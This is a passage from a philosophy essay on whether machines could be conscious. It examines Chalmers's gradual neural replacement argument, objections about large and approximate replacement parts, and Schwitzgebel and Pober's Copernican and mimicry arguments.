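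For conscious experience, he adapts Chalmers's argument about switching circuits. In his version, a person called Blocky has a brain just like yours, except that an automated set of spreadsheets does the work of his visual cortex. The spreadsheets send the rest of his brain the same signals that your visual cortex would send. A switch then gives Blocky your visual cortex and gives you his spreadsheets.

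Blocky's brain has the same inputs and outputs before and after the switch. On Pelczar's view of belief, Blocky therefore goes on believing that his visual experience is steady. Pelczar thinks a sane and sober person could not be wrong about a sudden, dramatic change in experience, so no such change occurs. After the switch, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so he must see as you did. Since his experience did not change, he must have seen that way with the spreadsheets too.

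The argument depends mostly on the claim that beliefs are input-output properties. Pelczar acknowledges that an opponent could instead identify beliefs with the internal features that support those properties, but finds no good reason to. Ordinary explanations give some reason. Describing the weak bonds inside a glass explains why it shattered better than saying it was disposed to shatter. Someone might similarly expect a belief to be part of what explains a person's dispositions.

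Blocky brings back the problem of vacuous truth, because Pelczar's conclusion is about what the laws of nature allow. Even a look-up table for a single neuron would not fit in the universe, and Blocky's spreadsheets would have to do the work of a whole visual cortex. If Blocky can't exist, the claim that his experience can't change is trivially true, and nothing follows about systems that can exist. Pelczar would do better to replace the spreadsheets with an artificial neural network, which he regards as more realistic.

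If Pelczar is right, the chemistry inside the brain is no obstacle to a conscious machine, because only the inputs and outputs at the brain's edge have to match. The match need not be perfect, since he holds that systems with similar inputs and outputs have correspondingly similar minds. But his view makes gradual replacement unnecessary. If he is wrong, large replacement parts create a new difficulty for Chalmers's argument.

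In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers dismisses the idea that experience might vanish when one component is replaced. If it did, he says, one could replace that component in ten or more smaller pieces. Either experience would fade over those pieces, or it would vanish with one of them, which one could then divide further. Unless experience faded at some stage, replacing a single tiny component would have to eliminate a whole field of experience, which he finds extremely unlikely.

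This reasoning requires small replacements to be possible. If engineers could replace the brain only in a hundred large pieces, each piece would contain about 860 million neurons. Experience might vanish when one of those pieces was replaced, and nobody could divide that replacement into smaller steps to show how strange this was. An opponent could say that the person's experience of color depended on processes inside the replaced piece, and that the new device produces the right signals without those processes.

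Cao's doubts are also weaker for large parts with a narrow task. She thinks nothing very different from a brain could match all of a brain's functions in ordinary life. But she is agnostic, "or even optimistic", about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there. A device that handled only vision, for the few seconds Joe admires the uniforms, might be such a case. It would still have to send the right signals to the rest of a living brain.

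### Approximate replacement

Even if no part can match a neuron exactly, some part might come very close. Godfrey-Smith and Seth deny that this would save the argument. Godfrey-Smith says that if experience depends on a process, then that process lasting a millisecond longer is already a tiny difference in experience. Seth writes that if the system behaves differently, there is "no pressure" to suppose that consciousness remains.

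They are right that the original argument no longer applies, because a Joe with slightly inexact chips is not an isomorph of the original person, and so the invariance principle does not cover him. But if he still exclaims over the uniforms, only a few milliseconds late, the delay seems far too small to explain why he would see only murky pink.

This reply assumes that a small change in function cannot bring a large loss of experience. Let *f* measure how far a hybrid's functioning departs from the original person's, and let *e* be the share of experience that is missing, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. One version of the assumption is

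e ≤ Kf,

where K is a fixed number. If the match is exact, *f* is 0, so no experience is missing, whatever K is. If it is inexact, K matters. With *f* at 0.01, the formula guarantees that some experience remains only if K is less than 100. Nobody knows the value of K, or has an agreed way to measure *f* or *e*.

A weaker assumption is that experience changes continuously with function, so that a small enough change in function always brings only a small loss of experience. This avoids choosing a value for K, but leaves open how small the change must be. Both assumptions also imply that a perfect functional match involves no loss of experience, which opponents of the invariance principle deny. Either assumption therefore needs its own support, such as the everyday cases in which experience and function decline together.

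In a footnote about the sudden disappearance of experience, Chalmers notes that a small cause has a large effect in some physical systems, but that the effect still passes through intermediate values. He says that in all known fundamental laws, one quantity depends continuously on another, and that combining continuous relations never produces a true jump. This is a good reason to doubt that replacing one neuron could eliminate all experience at once, but it doesn't rule out a very steep decline.

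The magnetism of an iron magnet declines steeply as its temperature approaches 770 degrees Celsius. Over the final few degrees, the magnet loses the last of its magnetism while its length and weight hardly change. If experience depends this steeply on some property of the brain, a hybrid could be close to the original in most respects and still have lost nearly all of its experience.

The choice of what to measure therefore matters as much as the size of the change. Suppose Godfrey-Smith is right that large-scale electrical rhythms are essential to experience, and that a set of chips reproduces nearly all of the spikes but none of the rhythms. Then *f* is close to 0 when measured by spikes but as large as it can be when measured by rhythms. Defenders of approximate replacement therefore cannot conclude from normal behavior alone that every important function has survived.

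Defenders of the argument can make a better case by comparing the chips' errors with the variation in a living brain. Tiredness, a fever or a cup of coffee can change the timing and strength of neural activity, and nobody thinks coffee removes most of a person's experience. If all the differences between a hybrid and the original, including those in rhythm, are no larger than the original's own variation on an ordinary day, then they are not a plausible cause of a large loss of experience. The opponent would have to blame the change of material instead, and Chalmers's original reasoning about Joe applies to that claim almost unchanged.

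Seth's phrase is therefore fair for large differences but too strong for small ones. If the person stammers, confuses colors and stops mentioning the uniforms, experience could fade along with these abilities, as it does in drowsy people, without anyone being strangely mistaken. The argument loses force gradually as the hybrid's functioning gets worse.

Even a successful approximate version of the argument would show only that rich experience survives, perhaps slightly altered, whereas the invariance principle requires it to stay exactly the same. Nor would it address Mogensen's suggestion that whether a hybrid has the original experience could become indeterminate without that experience ever fading.

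People might be convinced before the philosophical question is settled. Chalmers predicts that once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these people are conscious. Parts that ran a millisecond late would be just as persuasive, since no friend could notice the delay. But this predicts only what people would believe, and they could believe it even if the parts left out something essential to consciousness.

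### Machine consciousness without replacement

If all of these repairs failed, we would lose the replacement argument as a reason to believe that machines could be conscious, but that would not show that they couldn't be. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that his criticism doesn't show that biological details matter, or that a computer designed like today's could not reproduce everything important. Chalmers also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on replacing neurons. Nobody understands how neurons could produce experience any better than how silicon could, and nobody has found a difference in principle between them, so he thinks we should start by assuming that both can.

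Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, rejects the replacement argument but thinks that consciousness can occur in very different materials. He doubts both that silicon duplicates are possible and that a duplicate's reports would be good evidence. If experience faded during the replacement, the chips would still supply the brain's introspective processes with their usual inputs, so the person would go on reporting that nothing had changed. He says introspection should fail in exactly this kind of case.

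Schwitzgebel's alternative is named after Copernicus, who removed the Earth from the center of the universe. Without evidence to the contrary, astronomers assume that our position in the universe is not special. He applies the same default to consciousness. If many species plan, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, it would be suspicious for us to be the only ones with any experience.

Pober and Schwitzgebel develop this into an argument with three premises. The first is that at least a thousand species of this kind exist at some time in the observable universe. That requires only one per billion galaxies, but the median estimate in one survey of scientists was more than one technological civilization per galaxy.

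The next premise is that these species differ substantially in what they are made of. The elements used by life on Earth could form an enormous number of possible sets of amino acids, thousands of which might work as well as ours. Silicon can form many more stable compounds in sulfuric acid, which forms clouds on Venus, than in water, so life in sulfuric acid might have molecules with carbon backbones and silicon attached to them. But Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that life with silicon backbones is almost certainly impossible.

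The last premise is that some of the species with different chemistry are conscious. If only 2 percent of the thousand species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 percent were, two hundred species would be conscious. All two hundred might share our chemistry, but Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect this. They expect any line between conscious and unconscious species to match some important difference in what the species can do, and they doubt that chemistry alone would produce such a difference.

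One can object that we are not a random sample of intelligent species. Only conscious beings can wonder about their own experience, so we would find ourselves conscious even if almost every other intelligent species were not. Schwitzgebel imagines outsiders with a consciousness detector who test species after species without success, and who would then be astonished to find humans conscious. But we did not learn about our own consciousness by testing one species after another. His argument is stronger if we take its point to be that anyone who thinks only our chemistry supports experience should explain what is special about it.

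The argument doesn't require any alien to have parts that match human neurons. Pober and Schwitzgebel grant that humanlike consciousness might need something very close to human neurons, but point out that other kinds of consciousness might not. A silicon system that could never duplicate anyone's brain might therefore still have experiences of its own.

The two disagree about whether actual computer chips could support such experiences. Pober thinks we should assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise, and their argument gives no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel is more open. He thinks ruling out conscious AI because of its material would require showing that silicon cannot support sufficiently sophisticated behavior, or that it has some other disadvantage compared with carbon. He regards the failure of neural replacement as very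 weak evidence of either.

Even on his view, sophisticated behavior is not always enough to justify assuming that something is conscious. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober withdraw that default assumption for machines that people design to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. One example would be a machine that talks about its feelings because its makers built it to imitate human talk. A brain of approximate replacement parts would be different, because its makers would have copied the functions of the neurons that produce such talk.
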